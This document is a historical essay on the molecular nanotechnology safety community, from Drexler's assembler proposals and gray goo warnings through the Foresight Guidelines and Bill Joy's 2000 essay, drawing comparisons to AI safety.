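# What happened to the molecular nanotechnology safety community when the technology stalled, and what AI safety can learn from it

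## Molecular nanotechnology and the danger its advocates saw, 1981–1998

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is the proposed ability to build large objects with atomic precision using programmable molecular machines. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler published the idea in a scientific journal in 1981 and introduced it to the general public in 1986 with the book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler expected the machines to bring enormous wealth and cure most diseases, but warned that they could also destroy life on Earth. Also in 1986, Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, and a small community formed around it. Its members promoted the technology, argued about how to make it safe, and wrote voluntary rules for the laboratories that would one day build it. As of December 2026, nobody has built the general-purpose machines they had in mind.

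What happened to that community is relevant to people in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. They also warn of dangers that are mostly in the future, and many of them work close to the people building the technology. The comparison is limited because AI exists and is still advancing fast, so the history of MNT would apply to a slowdown that has not happened.

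### The assembler

Chemists mostly make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid and waiting for heat to knock some of the molecules together at the right angle and hard enough to bond. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed a molecular machine that would hold reactive molecules in position and force them together, so that bonds formed only where the designer wanted them. This method later became known as mechanosynthesis.

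The evidence that such machines could exist came from living cells. Bacteria swim with a rotary motor, collagen works as cable, and the ribosome, the cell's protein factory, strings amino acids together in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler proposed starting with proteins. Engineers would learn to design new ones, build simple machines out of them, and then use those machines to build a second generation from stiffer materials. The second generation could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

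In 1981 nobody could predict from a protein's sequence what shape it would fold into, which looked like a serious problem for the plan. Drexler replied that a designer does not need to understand every protein, only to find some that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids allows about 10¹³⁰⁰ different sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ of them folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would still be available. This part of the argument held up well. By 1988, as Drexler noted in a short follow-up, chemists had designed a small protein from scratch, and it was more than twice as stable as natural proteins of its size.

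Drexler openly admitted that the rest of his case relied on analogy. He argued that anyone who rejected it would have to believe that protein design would stay impossible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of protein, or that protein machines cannot build better machines. This is a fair argument that nothing forbids such machines, but it doesn't show how much work building one would take, and Drexler wrote twice that it would be foolish to play that work down. Near the end he wrote, somewhat prophetically, "The longer the expected wait, however, the less the interest." Just after that, he mentioned the risks in a single phrase, a reminder that people who care about humanity's long-range future must consider the "opportunities and dangers" of the technology.

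*Engines of Creation* gave the full description of the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that positions reactive molecules to build structures, possibly including copies of itself. Drexler pictured a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long, made up of about a million atoms in all, in a passage reprinted at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The machine reads its instructions from a long molecule with a pattern of bumps. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm adds them to the workpiece a few atoms at a time. Drexler put the speed at a million operations a second, since fast enzymes already process molecules at nearly that rate and a very short arm can swing far more often than a long one.

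Even at that speed, one assembler would be too slow to make anything a person could hold. An old-fashioned vacuum tube, the example in a lecture on the Fourmilab website, contains about 10²³ atoms. An arm that places a million atoms a second would need about three billion years to finish it. So the assemblers would have to build more assemblers first. In this vocabulary, a replicator is an assembler system that can copy itself, including its instructions. The self-copying that later frightened people was in the design because the technology had no economic point without some way to multiply the machinery.

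*Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, is narrower in scope than *Engines*. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, that *Engines* tried to find the boundary of what might ever be possible, while *Nanosystems* made a more conservative case for fewer machines using fewer ingredients (*A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler*, 2015). The mature product is now a nanofactory, a fixed desktop machine in which rows of tiny mechanisms guide molecules together. With parts a nanometer apart moving at ten centimeters a second, a single mechanism would carry out about 100 million reactions a second. Other machines join the small pieces into larger ones. Drexler's illustration, which appears in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, is that if robots built a car from a thousand pieces, each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so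 on, about ten stages would separate the molecules from the car. Such a factory could make the parts of another factory, but none of its machines would move around freely on their own.

### Nanotechnology in the other sense

Most of what companies and laboratories now call nanotechnology does not resemble this. Lane recalls in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* that researchers in the 1980s and 1990s learned to make buckminsterfullerene (a hollow ball of carbon atoms), carbon nanotubes, quantum dots and nanowires. These are nanomaterials, which are particles, tubes and films smaller than about 100 nanometers. They have useful properties, and companies sell them. They have no arms or instruction tape and do not copy themselves. The main danger is that some may be toxic.

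Drexler was partly responsible for the shared name. *Engines of Creation* used "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" interchangeably and spread the word widely, but a looser meaning was already in circulation. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, a British trade journal reported in November 1987 on public funding for "nanotechnology" in the sense of any product with dimensions or tolerances between 0.1 and 100 nanometers, and Foresight was already defending its own usage. It lost that argument, mostly because the broad definition suited so many people. Kaiser (2006), in *Notes toward a Nanotech Timeline*, found that the number of scientific articles with "nano" in the title, abstract or keywords doubled about every seven years up to 1990 and every 3.3 years after that. Kaiser, a historian of science, gave some of the credit to new microscopes, but suspected that many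 researchers had relabeled existing work because doing so was easy and could bring in conferences, publicity and grants.

For a while the confusion made the advocates' field seem to be advancing faster than it was. *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program* (Smith, 1998), a sympathetic master's thesis from Virginia Tech, listed patents on fullerene products among the highlights of progress, with nine in 1992, 24 in 1993 and 61 in 1994. Fullerenes are carbon molecules that might one day serve as machine parts, but the patents didn't measure how close anyone was to building an assembler.

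### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler's best-known calculation estimates how long a replicator would take to copy itself. He put an arm at about a million atoms, a simple computer at about 100 million, and the whole replicator at less than 150 million, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms a second, assembling a billion atoms would take 1,000 seconds, or nearly seventeen minutes, close to the time a bacterium needs to divide under good conditions.

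Ten hours contain 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying. If only the original machine did the work, it would turn out 36 copies. But each copy makes copies too, so the population doubles every round, and 2³⁶ is 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion. For all that, the 69 billion would be hard to find on a tabletop. If the atoms are carbon, one replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms and the whole population 1.4 milligrams. The trouble comes in the following day:

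| Time elapsed | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 milligrams |
| 15.6 hours | 56 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 kilograms |
| 18.3 hours | 66 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 metric tons |
| 38.3 hours | 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms, more than the Earth |

The multiplication is correct, and Drexler's statement that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day follows from it. But it assumes a ready supply of material and energy. Drexler set the replicator afloat in a bottle of chemicals that were already refined and also supplied the energy. A kilogram of usable material would run out before the sixteenth hour. The calculation also assumes that every copy starts work the moment it is finished. Freitas and Merkle call such machines "birth-mature" and contrast them with Fibonacci's rabbits, which must grow up before they breed and so multiply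 much more slowly. Finally, it assumes that no copy breaks or has to wait for its next molecule. Well before the last row of the table, growth would depend on how fast matter and energy could reach the machines, and hardly at all on the speed of the arm.

A replicator outside the bottle would have to find its own material, take it apart, and gather energy. The computer scientist Nick Szabo pointed out that even bacteria do not manage this alone, since they live off the food web around them. The simplest self-sufficient organism may be the lichen, which grows very slowly. Szabo thought that the ability to live off anything probably slows replication. Popular versions of the story soon stopped distinguishing between replicators that were supplied with material and those that had to find their own. In October 1987, the home-computer magazine Compute! repeated the fifteen minutes and the 68 billion,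 but its replicators built their offspring from "air or mud."

Drexler did fear replicators in the open, though the worry did not depend on outweighing the planet. Gray goo is the scenario in which autonomous replicators, devices that carry both the machinery and the instructions to copy themselves, escape control and consume the living world. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of the day crowd out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. All this needs is a machine that competes better than the organisms it meets. Natural bacteria prove that small things can copy themselves in the wild. Whether a designed one could do so much faster, on a wider diet, was the open question, and the bottle calculation cannot settle it. (Later technical work, by Drexler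 among others, moved the concern from accidents to deliberate misuse.)

Writers had been imagining runaway machines since the 1910s, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* documents. Drexler added a first discussion of safeguards for machines of molecular size.

### The strategy in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler thought responsible people should build assemblers first, rather than try to stop the work. He argued that armies and companies would want assemblers too badly for a halt to hold, and that a ban in one country would push the work underground or abroad, where nobody careful could watch it.

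Much of the rest of the plan concerned how such a leader should behave. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of the book, dangerous experiments would take place in sealed laboratories, and assemblers released from them could make only approved products. A large consortium would develop the core technology in the open, so that rival powers would have less reason to suspect a weapons program. The plan also required building defenses before the threat appeared. Drexler called these defenses active shields, machines that would patrol for hostile replicators somewhat as white blood cells patrol for germs. He also stressed preparation in his warning about gray goo, writing that dangerous replicators could be too tough and too quick to stop, "at least if we make no preparation."

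Preparation takes time, so the public had to start arguing early. Drexler wanted "fact forums," hearings with due process in which a knowledgeable and impartial jury would establish the technical facts before politicians decided what to do about them. Some years before the World Wide Web, he also wanted a hypertext publishing network where readers of a claim could see at once whether anyone had refuted it.

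Anyone who accepted this strategy had a safety reason to promote the technology. Attracting talent and money to open, conscientious groups would make it more likely that one of them developed it first. This reasoning is coherent, but it is hard for outsiders to distinguish from ordinary enthusiasm. The warning and the sales pitch both depended on the claim that assemblers were feasible and on their way, so a listener who doubted that claim had little reason to heed either.

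### Foresight and its sister institute

The Foresight Institute opened as *Engines* came out and adopted the book's program. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM) followed in 1991 and concentrated on research. The two shared people from the start. By October 1993, according to Foresight's newsletter, Drexler was chairman of Foresight and a senior research fellow at IMM. Ralph Merkle, who ran a computational nanotechnology project at Xerox's Palo Alto research center, advised IMM. Foresight's advisors included Marvin Minsky, the MIT AI pioneer who wrote the foreword to *Engines*; Arthur Kantrowitz, the engineering professor who had submitted Drexler's 1981 paper to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*; and Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Much of the money came from enthusiasts. "Senior Associates" pledged support for five years, and entrepreneurs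 paid for prizes.

Foresight held its first conference in Palo Alto in October 1989, and the speakers included scientists from IBM, AT&T Bell Labs and DuPont. The Foresight Institute's *1989*, a retrospective on the meeting, records that Drexler outlined a design for an assembler and that Merkle spoke about how to control self-replicating systems. Merkle continued to work on both the technology and its dangers. In a 1992 text that Smith quotes, he named two major risks of replicators: they might copy themselves unchecked, or they might accumulate copying errors and begin to evolve. In 1993 he sat on the committee that awarded Foresight's first Feynman Prize, $5,000 for the young researcher who had done most to advance MNT. Under the rules, work "clearly leading toward the construction of a general-purpose molecular assembler" would receive special consideration. The winner, Charles Musgrave,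 had modeled a tool for removing single hydrogen atoms from a surface.

In 1996 Foresight added a Grand Prize of $250,000 for the first team to build both a nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale computing device. It later added prizes for students, journalists and a government official. The money it gave away in these years rewarded progress toward the technology, and none of the prizes listed in Foresight's own history went specifically to work on safety. The warnings may still have been sincere. Merkle's were specific, and safety was on the agenda at members' gatherings, including one in 1995 that discussed computer security as a condition of safe development.

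One report in the 1993 newsletter shows how advocates combined promotion with caution. Tom McKendree, a doctoral student in engineering, had spent two months visiting Japanese laboratories, and kept hearing that researchers there would take MNT seriously once somebody built one of the components Drexler had modeled. McKendree understood this attitude but thought it unwise, because designers might have worked out so much by then that large-scale use would follow the first demonstration too quickly for institutions to respond. This is a reasonable argument for starting early, but acting on a technology before any of it works is a lot to ask of an experimental scientist.

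### When it would come

The advocates' time estimates were less rash than their reputation suggests. Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist who reviewed *Engines* favorably, reported Drexler's estimate as under fifty years and agreed with it. In 1991, Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit called the timetable "unpredictable" in the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of their book *Unbounding the Future*. They wrote that it might be ten years or a hundred, depending on what people chose to work on.

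At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler what advances to expect by 2010 if MNT got the kind of support that biotechnology had enjoyed. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not the pace of a research program. He then said that major applications in fifteen years, or about 2007, would not be surprising. Smith reports that a software entrepreneur founded a company in the mid-1990s to build the first assembler within ten years. As late as 2004, Freitas and Merkle put most estimates at one to four decades and themselves thought one to two plausible.

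Drexler's reply to Gore shows the weakness of all these figures. The physics in *Nanosystems* (1992) could show that a bearing would turn, but not how many more years of chemistry it would take to build one. The hedges were honest, but they were repeated less widely than the numbers, and Drexler hedged less in other settings. In a 1993 contribution to *Wired*, now in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he wrote as if research had already settled both that the devices would work and how to build them.

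### The first hostile press

For several years hardly anyone disputed the idea in print. In 1990 the *Whole Earth Review* ran an exchange between the science journalist Simson Garfinkel and Drexler that challenged the technical claims and let Drexler answer (Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy, 1990). The editor, Kevin Kelly, introduced it with relief, because public criticism of the idea's feasibility had been "nonexistent." Most chemists who thought the idea was science fiction ignored it rather than writing rebuttals. At the end of the decade, George Whitesides of Harvard, a pioneer of molecular self-assembly, credited Drexler with imagination in MIT Technology Review, but said that enthusiasm for most of the ideas had, if anything, declined since the start of the decade as expertise in making small structures grew.

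In April 1996, *Scientific American*, which both scientists and members of Congress might read, published an attack on molecular nanotechnology. *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996) contrasted the "nanoists" and their prophecy of global abundance with the researchers who actually worked at the scale of billionths of a meter. Its tone hurt as much as its content. In a letter in the Foresight Institute's archive, a reader complained that Stix had likened people at a Foresight conference to acolytes and Drexler to Mr. Peabody, the know-it-all cartoon dog with a time machine, and had ended by comparing the field to cargo cult science. "Cargo cult science" was Richard Feynman's phrase for work that copies the outward forms of science without the substance. Foresight had named its prizes after Feynman and treated his 1959 lecture on building things atom by atom as the founding text.

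Foresight responded on the Web, then a new place for such a dispute, by posting the article with a rebuttal. The record of the exchange is the Foresight Institute's own *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, so it gives one party's view. On April 5 the magazine replied that the proper way to comment was a letter to the editor. Foresight answered on April 13 that its Web publication was fair use. The editor-in-chief, John Rennie, defended the article on May 10, and Foresight posted his letter too, with a point-by-point response and the comment "We had fun writing this." Merkle then added his own analysis. Foresight's index of the dispute also lists a later correction by the magazine.

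Foresight's main complaint was that Stix had questioned MNT without offering a technical criticism of it. This was a fair objection to his argument, since calling people acolytes doesn't refute them. But it also shows that Foresight thought the dispute was about its members' calculations, and wanted somebody to find the mistake in them. The experimenters Stix relied on wanted a device, or at least a credible way to make one, and no rebuttal could supply that. The hypertext debate that Drexler had hoped for in 1986 did take place, but it left the two sides roughly where they had been.

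Two years later the subject was gaining respect, though not always to Drexler's benefit. Nobel laureates had lent it what Smith called a halo effect, and federal agencies were inviting proposals. A National Academy of Sciences panel on self-assembling materials had drawn on many of the same sources as Smith but had not cited Drexler. Smith looked for any open effort to monitor the field's progress for risks and found none. He suggested as a precedent the biologists who, in the 1970s, paused some of their own recombinant DNA experiments, met at Asilomar in California, and agreed on containment rules before the government imposed any.

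## The Foresight Guidelines and voluntary self-governance, 1999–2006

Members of the Foresight Institute had talked about safety rules for more than ten years before they wrote any down. On February 19–21, 1999, Foresight and IMM brought twelve people to Monterey, California, to draft a set. Drexler and Merkle came, as did Christine Peterson of Foresight and Neil Jacobstein of IMM, who wrote most of the later versions. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who also attended, described the group in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003) as drawn from science, defense, environmental work and the law. The participants disagreed about what to emphasize but produced a common draft.

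The group wanted the organizations that funded MNT research to adopt the rules, and hoped that laboratories would then police themselves. Legal enforcement could follow once the rules were specific enough. The first public version, on the Foresight Institute's website, lists possible means of enforcement, including laboratory certificates, random inspections and insurance requirements.

### The recombinant DNA model

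Like Smith the year before, the drafters looked to the biologists of the 1970s. By 1972 biologists could cut almost any DNA and splice the pieces into molecules that bacteria would copy. Paul Berg was working with tumor viruses and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some colleagues feared that his experiment might create an infectious cancer. Berg put it off. In 1974 leading researchers called for a moratorium on the riskiest work, and laboratories generally observed it.

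The Asilomar conference of February 1975 set the terms for resuming recombinant DNA research. Experiments would need physical containment, meaning specially equipped laboratories and trained staff, and biological containment, meaning bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these terms into rules for the research it funded. The rules did not bind private companies, but many followed them anyway, and some licensing agreements required it. As the early fears came to look exaggerated, NIH relaxed the rules.

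This appealed to people who wanted MNT both built and kept safe because scientists had raised the alarm themselves and kept control of the response, Congress had largely stayed out, and a new industry had grown up. Reynolds thought it the most successful case of technology control in the twentieth century. Most of it was "soft law," meaning professional habit and expectation, which any colleague could help enforce. But Reynolds also thought self-regulation had gone so smoothly that Americans hardly discussed genetically modified food until the late 1990s, which let its opponents set the terms of the argument.

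The two cases differed in ways that mattered later. NIH funded much of the research, so it could attach conditions to the money, while Foresight had no grants to withhold. The scientists at Asilomar were also writing rules for experiments they wanted to resume, whereas nobody at Monterey had such an experiment waiting, because nobody knew how to build a replicator.

### What version 3.7 required

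The guidelines went through several private drafts. Merkle attached an early one to congressional testimony in June 1999, according to the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein 2006). The participants were still debating whether the text was ready for wide release when Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of self-replicating technologies appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Foresight invited Joy to a workshop on the draft in May and published version 3.7 on June 14. Readers could comment on individual passages with a program called Crit, a small-scale example of the hypertext criticism that Drexler had called for in 1986.

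Version 3.7 opens with general principles for policy, followed by seven development principles and six design guidelines. Only the first of those seven development principles, and none of the design guidelines, contains the word "must": "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The other twelve items cover what developers "should" do or what the drafters "discouraged," such as letting replicators evolve.

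The first rule sets a goal, and most of the others are ways to reach it. Freitas and Merkle quote a list by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group, of what a gray goo machine would need. It would have to move, protect itself with a shell, carry its own instructions, turn whatever it found into usable material, and build with that material. A machine that lacks any one of these abilities cannot replicate out of control, so a designer can prevent runaway replication by leaving one out.

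The "vitamin" rule makes the machine depend on a fuel or ingredient that it cannot make and that does not exist in nature, much as the Asilomar bacteria depended on the laboratory. If the owners supplied enough of the ingredient for a million machines, Drexler's replicators, which double every 1,000 seconds, would use it up after about twenty doublings, or five and a half hours. The whole population would then weigh about 20 nanograms. The safeguard fails if a natural substance is a good enough substitute. It also fails if somebody keeps supplying the ingredient, which a technology for building molecules to order would presumably be good at making.

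A second safeguard, the broadcast design, keeps the instructions out of the machines. A computer elsewhere transmits each step, and the machines carry it out as they receive it. A machine that drifts out of range stops, and the whole population stops if the operator switches off the transmitter. But anyone who captures or imitates the transmitter controls all the machines at once. By version 6, Jacobstein was describing encrypted broadcasts, which would keep out an impostor as long as the key stayed secret.

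If a replicator did carry its own plans, version 3.7 called for encrypting them so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. This was meant to prevent evolution, the second of the two risks Merkle had named in 1992. If a machine gets one digit wrong when copying an ordinary blueprint, the offspring may still work slightly differently, and a variant that spreads faster will take over. With a properly encrypted blueprint, the same error turns the decoded plan into nonsense, so no offspring can be built from it and natural selection has no variants to act on. Some common ciphers don't provide this protection, because a single wrong digit in the coded text produces only a single wrong digit in the message. A bigger limitation is that the machine must hold the key to read its own plans, so a capable thief could take it apart and extract the key. The method therefore works better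 against accidents than against the "piracy" that the drafters also hoped it would discourage.

Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson was most interested in the encryption part, and that he wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar to keep viruses from hijacking their genes.

Under two smaller measures in the same rule, designers were to route control signals through the whole device, so that a broken-off part could not keep working alone, and to program in termination dates. A termination date is a poor defense against a population that doubles so quickly, because it could be enormous before the date arrived. Reynolds suggested limiting the number of generations, which addresses that danger better. A limit of twenty would hold the descendants of one machine to about a million, as long as the counter never failed.

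Audit trails record what a system has copied, so investigators can trace an escape to its source and a careless developer can expect to be caught. They do not stop a replicator, and although they are useful when the operator is honest, somebody building a weapon would leave them out.

Under the remaining rules, developers should guard their designs and share the capacity to develop molecular manufacturing only with "responsible actors" who had agreed to the Guidelines. Finished products could go to anyone unless they threatened global security. Companies and countries that refused the rules should be put at a disadvantage in getting technology and reaching markets. Developers who complied might get cheaper insurance, an idea from Joy. These rules assumed that the careful developers would be ahead and own things the others needed. Reynolds compared access limits to the controls on explosives,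 which people get around with fertilizer and fuel oil, or by theft, bribery and blackmail.

### Accident and abuse

The technical safeguards work only if the builder wants them. Freitas and Merkle argued that a designer could make the chance of a malfunction as low as desired by adding dozens of independent controls. That reasoning is sound for accidents. If three safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, independently of one another, all three fail together one time in a billion. But a person who wants a weapon leaves out all three, so the failures are no longer independent.

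The drafters knew that the guidelines could not fully prevent deliberate abuse. Reynolds wrote that the real problem was "not accident, but abuse," and expected built-in protections to help against abuse but not prevent it. Jacobstein conceded in version 6 that a skilled and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and embedded controls. He proposed an "immune system" of defensive machines, similar to the active shields in *Engines of Creation*. He acknowledged that attackers might turn such a system against its owners, and that defenders would have to keep improving it.

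Version 3.7 of the Guidelines argued against banning the technology because, even if a ban were 99.99 percent effective, the remaining 0.01 percent would develop it anyway, and everyone else would face them without it. Voluntary rules have a similar problem, since rules that nobody enforces would have at least as many violators. Unlike a ban, they would leave the careful majority with the technology and able to build defenses. But this would help only if the defenses came in time, and the Guidelines contained no plan for building them.

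Nobody could test any of these safeguards. Biologists had been able to relax their rules because they ran thousands of experiments under them and saw what happened, but the MNT drafters could revise theirs only in response to comments. In *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, an abstract for a Foresight conference talk, Jacobstein asked what the safeguards' technical strengths and weaknesses were and whether the Guidelines were justified in asserting that self-replicating assemblers were theoretically feasible.

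### Scorecards and factories

In 2004 Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines as three checklists, one each for professionals, industry and government. Users scored themselves on each item from 0 (no compliance) to 5 (high compliance), for a maximum of 40, 40 and 55 points respectively. He took the format from the quality programs then common in large companies. Version 4, on the Foresight Institute's website, presents the change as a step from loose recommendations toward measuring what people did.

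The content of the checklists also changed, reflecting a paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix had just argued that nanofactories needed no self-replicating machines. Version 3.7 allowed developers to build replicators within limits, while version 4 excludes them from the ordinary manufacturing system and requires approval and controlled conditions for any exception. The drafters compared a single machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket.

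Version 4 was also the first to address nanomaterials. It recommended early studies of their toxicity and controls on workers' exposure to carbon nanotubes through the lungs or skin. Version 6, from April 2006, listed nanomaterials as the first of three classes of nanotechnology, ahead of factory-style systems and replicators. It relied mostly on extensions of existing health and environmental law to govern nanomaterials. The title also changed, from "Molecular Nanotechnology" to "Responsible Nanotechnology Development."

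| Version | Form | Self-replication | Nanomaterials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 (June 2000) | Principles and design rules | Permitted with safeguards, never in the open environment | No specific rules |
| 4 (2004) | Three self-scored checklists | None in normal manufacturing; exceptions need approval | Toxicity studies an early priority |
| 6 (April 2006) | Checklists with a longer discussion | No autonomous replicators in manufacturing; controlled types possible for medicine or defense | A separate class with its own health risks |

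These changes brought the Guidelines only slightly closer to the technology that people were developing. Only the first of the eight items on version 4's industry checklist dealt with anything a nanotechnology company was selling in 2004. The other seven were about molecular manufacturing or self-replicating machines. A nanotube supplier could truthfully give itself full marks for preventing replicators from evolving, since it didn't make any replicators.

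Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, made a related complaint in a July 2005 lecture. She said the Guidelines let people score themselves but gave no guidance on what to do with the score. She reduced the rules to a flowchart and found that nearly half dealt openly or implicitly with self-replication, which the drafters themselves considered unnecessary and unlikely. She also objected that the drafters wanted rules that were both specific and minimal, when in her experience as a lawyer each attempt to cover another case made the rules longer.

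Rothblatt wanted a treaty organization to license replicators instead of banning them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added that a defense against hostile replicators would probably need to replicate as well. This was awkward for a community that had relied on active shields since 1986, and version 6 allows for the possibility. It still rules out autonomous replicators for manufacturing, but Jacobstein allowed that other replicating systems, under several layers of control, might have uses in medicine, monitoring and security.

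### Looking for adopters

Zyvex, a company whose stated goal was to build a limited kind of assembler, became the first corporate supporter of the Guidelines when it endorsed them on the day they came out. The Foresight Institute's announcement, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), quotes Zyvex's president, James Von Ehr, as pleased that two of the company's senior scientists, Merkle and Freitas, had helped to prepare them.

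Von Ehr made the most practical suggestion in the announcement, which was that grant-making agencies, "even military ones," should require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before funding advanced nanotechnology. This would have given the Guidelines what the NIH rules already had, a funder that could impose conditions. The Foresight Institute also posted instructions for anyone else who wanted to endorse the Guidelines.

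There is little sign that anyone adopted or enforced the guidelines. Freitas and Merkle's 2004 account calls Zyvex the first corporate supporter and mentions no other. Jacobstein's history of the revisions runs to April 2006 and lists individual commenters, but it names no company that adopted the rules, no agency that required them and no laboratory that anyone inspected. All three writers had good reason to report such successes. They may have missed a minor endorsement, but they would almost certainly have recorded a funder's requirement or a program of audits.

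Jacobstein used the guidelines in seminars at the Aspen Institute and presented them at a National Academy of Sciences workshop in 2005. Foresight's people got some of the guidelines' language into a House bill in 2003, but not into the final law. In version 6, Jacobstein repeated the two aims of the Monterey workshop and commented on each. He believed that the aim of starting a useful dialog had been achieved. On the aim of getting research sponsors to adopt the guidelines, he wrote that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult." Neither comment appears in the 2004 text.

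Jacobstein did not say who had objected. Companies that sold coatings or nanotubes had an obvious reason not to sign, since doing so would have associated their products with runaway machines they had no means of building, and would have invited regulation. The rules were also strict for their time. Freitas and Merkle judged them considerably more restrictive than the principles that companies engineering living replicators subscribed to, and Dyson called them "a bit too cautious." But even a document that nobody objected to would have had trouble finding signatories, because hardly anyone was trying to build an assembler. By contrast, the AI companies that later wrote safety frameworks were already building the systems those frameworks covered.

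### Rules with nothing yet to govern

The clearest criticism of the Guidelines came from James Lewis, a biochemist who had prepared version 6 for Foresight's website. In a talk in July 2009, he compared them with their model, Asilomar. Lewis (2009) argued in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* that Asilomar worked because the technology already existed and the moratorium had stopped researchers from using it, so they needed an agreement on safety before they could go back to work. The organizers also kept to one question that science could in principle answer, which was how much containment would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

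Self-replicating nanotechnology met none of these conditions. Lewis described it as a visionary proposal that was still decades away and that most scientists were skeptical of. None of the work needed over the following decade or so depended on rules for keeping replicators from escaping. Lewis thought the real counterpart of recombinant DNA in 1975 was nanomaterials, because companies were already selling them and some studies had raised concerns about them. He also concluded that people will not seriously discuss a technology's problems until they agree that it exists or is very likely to arrive soon.

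Reynolds had given the best reply six years earlier. He valued the Guidelines partly as protection against hasty legislation. He argued that Congress tends to discover a new technology through sensational press coverage and then legislate in a hurry. His example was a 1995 *Time* cover story on internet pornography, which many people credited with getting the Communications Decency Act passed. The story was based on a study that critics later discredited. If a similar panic broke out over nanotechnology, legislators could at least start from the Guidelines, which had been carefully considered. Reynolds also cited a Greenpeace-commissioned report that called a moratorium on nanotechnology impractical but warned that one might come anyway if the field failed to regulate itself.

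The events of 2000 give this argument some support. When Joy's essay appeared, Foresight already had a draft, brought Joy into the discussion, and published within about two months. The preparation had taken a weekend and some volunteers' time, little enough effort to be worthwhile even if the chance of needing it was small. This is evidence that an early draft helps its authors respond to critics, but it is little evidence of whether anybody would follow the rules. On that question, Lewis has the stronger case.

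Lewis also wanted to keep preparing. He proposed using the disputes over nanomaterials to establish a habit of open discussion and sound regulation, and holding Asilomar-like conferences on specific problems as the technology became more credible. His other suggestions included publicizing progress toward self-replicating nanotechnology, lobbying for more research money, and promoting films and books about the technology. As in 1986, concern about safety became a reason to promote the technology, this time because the public would not take the dangers seriously until it believed the machines were possible.

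Guidelines meant for use in an emergency also need someone to keep them up to date. Foresight released version 6 in April 2006, in time for David Forrest, a research associate, to present it at a Senate committee's meeting of nanotechnology stakeholders. The announcement, *Foresight nanotech R&D guidelines new version released*, invited comments for the next version, but no later version seems to have followed. Lewis still called the 2006 text current in a December 2009 version of the talk. Foresight's archive still presented it, marked as a draft, above a copyright notice that runs to 2024.

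Forrest meanwhile represented Foresight in work for the International Organization for Standardization, which had set up a nanotechnology committee in 2005. Part of his job was to defend the community's original meanings of its terms. He reported in *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* that after three years the committee had not yet ratified a definition of "nanotechnology."

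## Public alarm over gray goo and the advocates' retreat from it, 2000–2004

For fourteen years the advocates had warned about replicators mostly to people who shared their hopes. In the spring of 2000 Bill Joy, who wanted part of the research stopped, brought the warning to a much larger public with an essay in *Wired*. Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had worked on Unix and Java, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay as the magazine went on sale, called him an "unlikely prophet" who had broken ranks with an optimistic industry.

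### Joy's case for giving up research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled that *Engines of Creation* had given him a sense of calm when he read it in the 1980s. In 1989 he spoke at Foresight's first conference and said that scientists could not ignore the ethics of their work. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy reread Drexler and was dismayed at how little he remembered of the chapters on danger. He now thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years."

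This was the weakest step in Joy's argument. A molecule that works as a switch does not put atoms in place, and he connected the two only by saying that profits from molecular electronics would attract money to nanotechnology in general. The rest of the essay depends less on the date.

Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many." Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programs, but a small group or even one person might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction." The attacker would not have to be suicidal, since a device could be designed to affect only one region or people with particular genes. Because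 companies were doing most of the work, hardly anyone stood to profit from publicizing the dangers.

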